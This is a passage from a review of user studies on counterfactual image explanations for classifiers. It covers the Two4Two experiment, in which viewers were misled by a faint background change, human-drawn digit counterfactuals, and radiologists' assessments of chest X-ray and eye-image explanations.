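The results varied widely between attributes, which the overall averages don't show. Compared with the grid, the counterfactual series helped people identify leg position and colour but misled more of them about the background. All three differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. However, Sixt and colleagues had not preregistered these comparisons, which makes them weaker evidence than the overall result.

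Part of the benefit may come from a greater willingness to answer "relevant". On average, people who saw the counterfactual series gave this answer for 91% of the relevant attributes and 25% of the irrelevant ones, compared with 79% and 17% for people who saw the grid. Every visible change in a series happens while the score rises, so it is natural to suspect all of them.

Excluding participants may also have favoured the series. After reading the written answers, the researchers excluded anyone who had pasted the same text repeatedly or seriously misunderstood the instructions. They excluded 18 of the 80 people who had seen the series and 9 of the 80 who had seen the grid. If the series had caused some of the misunderstandings, excluding those people would make it look clearer than it was.

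People's ideas about evidence mattered too. Some people reasoned that colour must be irrelevant because both animals came in both colours, and most of these people missed the colour bias. Others accepted that Peekies only tended to be blue, which helped them deal with exceptions.

### A faint change in the background

To find out why the series misled people about the background, Sixt and colleagues trained an observer, a second network that estimates each attribute's value from a picture. They trained it on drawings in which all the attributes varied independently, so it couldn't use one attribute to guess another, unlike Heidemann and colleagues' detector, which did so with the torus and the icosphere.

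The observer measured the attributes of every image in each counterfactual series. For each attribute, the researchers subtracted the lowest value in a series from the highest, then averaged these differences over many series.

| Attribute | Average change along a series |
| --- | --- |
| Leg position | 0.662 |
| Block shape | 0.624 |
| Animal colour | 0.440 |
| Rotation to the side | 0.102 |
| Bending | 0.059 |
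| Background colour | 0.045 |

The background changed by about a tenth as much as the animal's colour. Some of that 0.045 may be measurement error, since the observer's typical error for the background was about 0.01, and subtracting the lowest value from the highest turns random errors into apparent change. But some participants also saw the change. In their written answers, 29 people said that the background stayed the same and 21 said that it changed. Twelve of those 21 concluded that it was relevant, and the other 9 thought the change too slight to matter. The 79% accuracy means that about 13 people got the background wrong, so noticing this faint change explains nearly all of the errors.

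Both groups of viewers were reasoning sensibly. They could not tell from the series whether a faint change drove the score or merely accompanied it. The name tag in the sceptics' example also changes only slightly, but that change does drive the score. Viewers who ignored all small changes would have correctly dismissed the background but also missed the tag.

The observer's measurements show a second problem, which the study's yes-or-no questions could not detect. Shape changed more than colour along the series (0.624 against 0.440), although the classifier responds more strongly and more consistently to colour. Anyone who ranked the two attributes by how much they visibly changed would have put them in the wrong order. This may be because shape usually varies with leg position in the training images, so moving towards a typical Stretchy also makes its blocks rounder. If so, these measurements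 show the problem with correlated attributes that sceptics describe, in a model that is exactly invertible.

### What the result leaves open

The counterfactual series in the Two4Two study follow a single direction that changes every relevant attribute at once, so the study didn't test disentangled dimensions. Separate traversals for legs, colour and background, each with its logits printed beside the images, might have prevented the mistake about the background, because viewers would have seen that the logit hardly changed as the background did. But five traversals take longer to study than one series, and the pilot studies had shown that participants' attention was limited.

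Other features of the study limit how far its results apply:

- The participants were not experts. A machine-learning engineer might be more cautious about a faint change, or know to ask for another test.
- The animals are simple drawings with few attributes. Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that fails on them would probably fail on photographs where features overlap. But the grid may depend more on this simplicity than the series does, since comparing 50 real photographs means comparing hundreds of details.
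- The questions listed the five attributes for the participants. Someone auditing a real classifier has to think of the name tag before asking whether it matters.
- The answers were only "relevant" or "irrelevant", so they couldn't show whether people understood that leg position mattered far more than shape.
- Everyone saw explanations of the same invertible network. Another classifier, or a StyleGAN or diffusion model as the generator, could give different results.

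Nobody appears to have repeated the study with StylEx, DISSECT or another method that separates dimensions. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Sixt and colleagues released the dataset, tutorial videos and questionnaire, and estimated that comparing one new method with the grid would cost about £1,400. Simulated teachers, like those in the experiments that repaired classifiers, cost even less. But neither they nor the language model that Gu and colleagues used as a viewer in 2026 can show whether a faint background change would mislead a person.

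User studies are uncommon even for counterfactuals in general. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey in which only 36 of 127 papers included any test with users, and about 7% compared different methods. The studies on images were often very small. One split 20 experts among ten conditions, with two people in each.

### The counterfactuals people draw themselves

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make their own counterfactuals. In their main experiment, 42 participants saw handwritten digits that a classifier had misread, such as a 5 that it had labelled a 3. They used a drawing tool to add or erase parts of each digit so that the classifier would read it correctly. The researchers also told one group to make the smallest possible change.

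Delaney and colleagues then compared these drawings with counterfactuals from four algorithms, including REVISE. People made larger edits than an algorithm that searches for the smallest change, and their finished digits looked more like typical examples of the correct class. The researchers conclude that the algorithms don't produce the kind of explanation people would give.

This is useful evidence about plausibility, but the participants knew nothing about how the classifier worked. They drew what a 5 should look like, which may not be what this classifier needed to classify an image as a 5. A method that imitated their drawings would probably please viewers more, but like *LeapFactual* it could hide the classifier's mistakes.

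### Radiologists and other clinicians

Clinicians can recognise signs of disease that an ordinary participant would miss, but most studies with clinicians have asked for their opinions. In *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2021) recruited 12 radiology residents to judge explanations of a classifier that detects an enlarged heart. Each resident saw six chest X-rays with no explanation, then with a heatmap, a CycleGAN's images and a counterfactual series, in random order. The counterfactual series came from an improved version of progressive exaggeration. The CycleGAN was trained without the classifier.

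After each explanation, the residents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they understood the classifier's assessment. Only the counterfactual series scored significantly higher than no explanation (p = 0.018), and its score wasn't significantly higher than the heatmap's. The test treated the 72 ratings of each type of explanation as independent, although they came from only 12 people, so this is weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.018 would normally be.

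The residents' comments show why a feeling of understanding is a poor measure. In 23 responses, residents who had seen no explanation linked a high rating to the classifier being right or to an assumption that it reasoned as they did. One wrote, "I assume the AI is just measuring the width of the heart". A radiologist would make the diagnosis that way, but the resident had seen no evidence that the classifier did.

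In 17 responses to the counterfactual series, residents also complained of changes in density, brightness or other properties unrelated to an enlarged heart. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned these as shortcuts, but say that confirming this would need more analysis. However, the residents made the same complaint in 17 responses to the CycleGAN, which was trained without the classifier. So I suspect that at least some of these changes reflect differences between the sick and healthy patients' X-rays, whether or not the classifier uses them.

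Other studies have asked clinicians somewhat different questions. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists assessed 240 predictions and rated their confidence that each was correct, once with a heatmap-style explanation and once with an animated counterfactual. Helping radiologists make this judgement is close to what a hospital needs from an explanation, but a good radiologist can often make it without knowing how the classifier reached its prediction. In *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues applied StylEx to chest X-rays and asked radiologists to rate how clinically relevant the explanations were. A low rating could mean that the explanation is bad or that it faithfully shows the classifier relying on a shortcut.

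Counterfactual X-rays may also help teach medicine, which is the subject of *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* (2026). Images used for teaching should show the disease accurately, because an X-ray that faithfully showed a classifier's shortcut would teach students the wrong sign.

Clinicians' knowledge is most useful for suggesting what an unfamiliar change might be. Traynis (2023) argues in *Explaining counterfactual images* that classifiers are easier to audit when physicians identify medically meaningful features in counterfactual images, and cites work on skin photographs. Lang and colleagues assembled a panel to interpret StylEx's attributes in this way for images of eyes and chest X-rays. Doctors can already see cataracts in photographs of the eye, so the panel could check the attributes against what a good classifier should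 have found. The attributes included the spoke-like streaks that mark one type of cataract.

For other predictions, the panel had no such guide. StylEx found that a thicker corneal arcus, a pale ring around the iris that becomes more common with age, made the classifier less likely to predict poorly controlled blood sugar. The panel had reason to expect the opposite, since blood sugar tends to rise with age. They suggested that the sickest patients had left the screening programme that supplied the photographs, so the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. This may be true, but experts can often find a reasonable explanation for a result in either direction. In other cases, the experts could see the image changing but couldn't describe or explain the change.

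Even the direction of a visible change can be hard to describe. The paper's abstract associates abnormal chest X-rays with underexposure, but its results section describes the same kind of attribute as overexposure, with darker images. To correct the problem, a hospital would need to know which was meant.

Some of the panel's interpretations would be easy to test. For example, the panel suspected that the low-haemoglobin classifier had learned to associate eyeliner with anaemia because both are more common among women. Researchers could test this without a generator by photographing the same people with and without eyeliner and comparing the classifier's scores.
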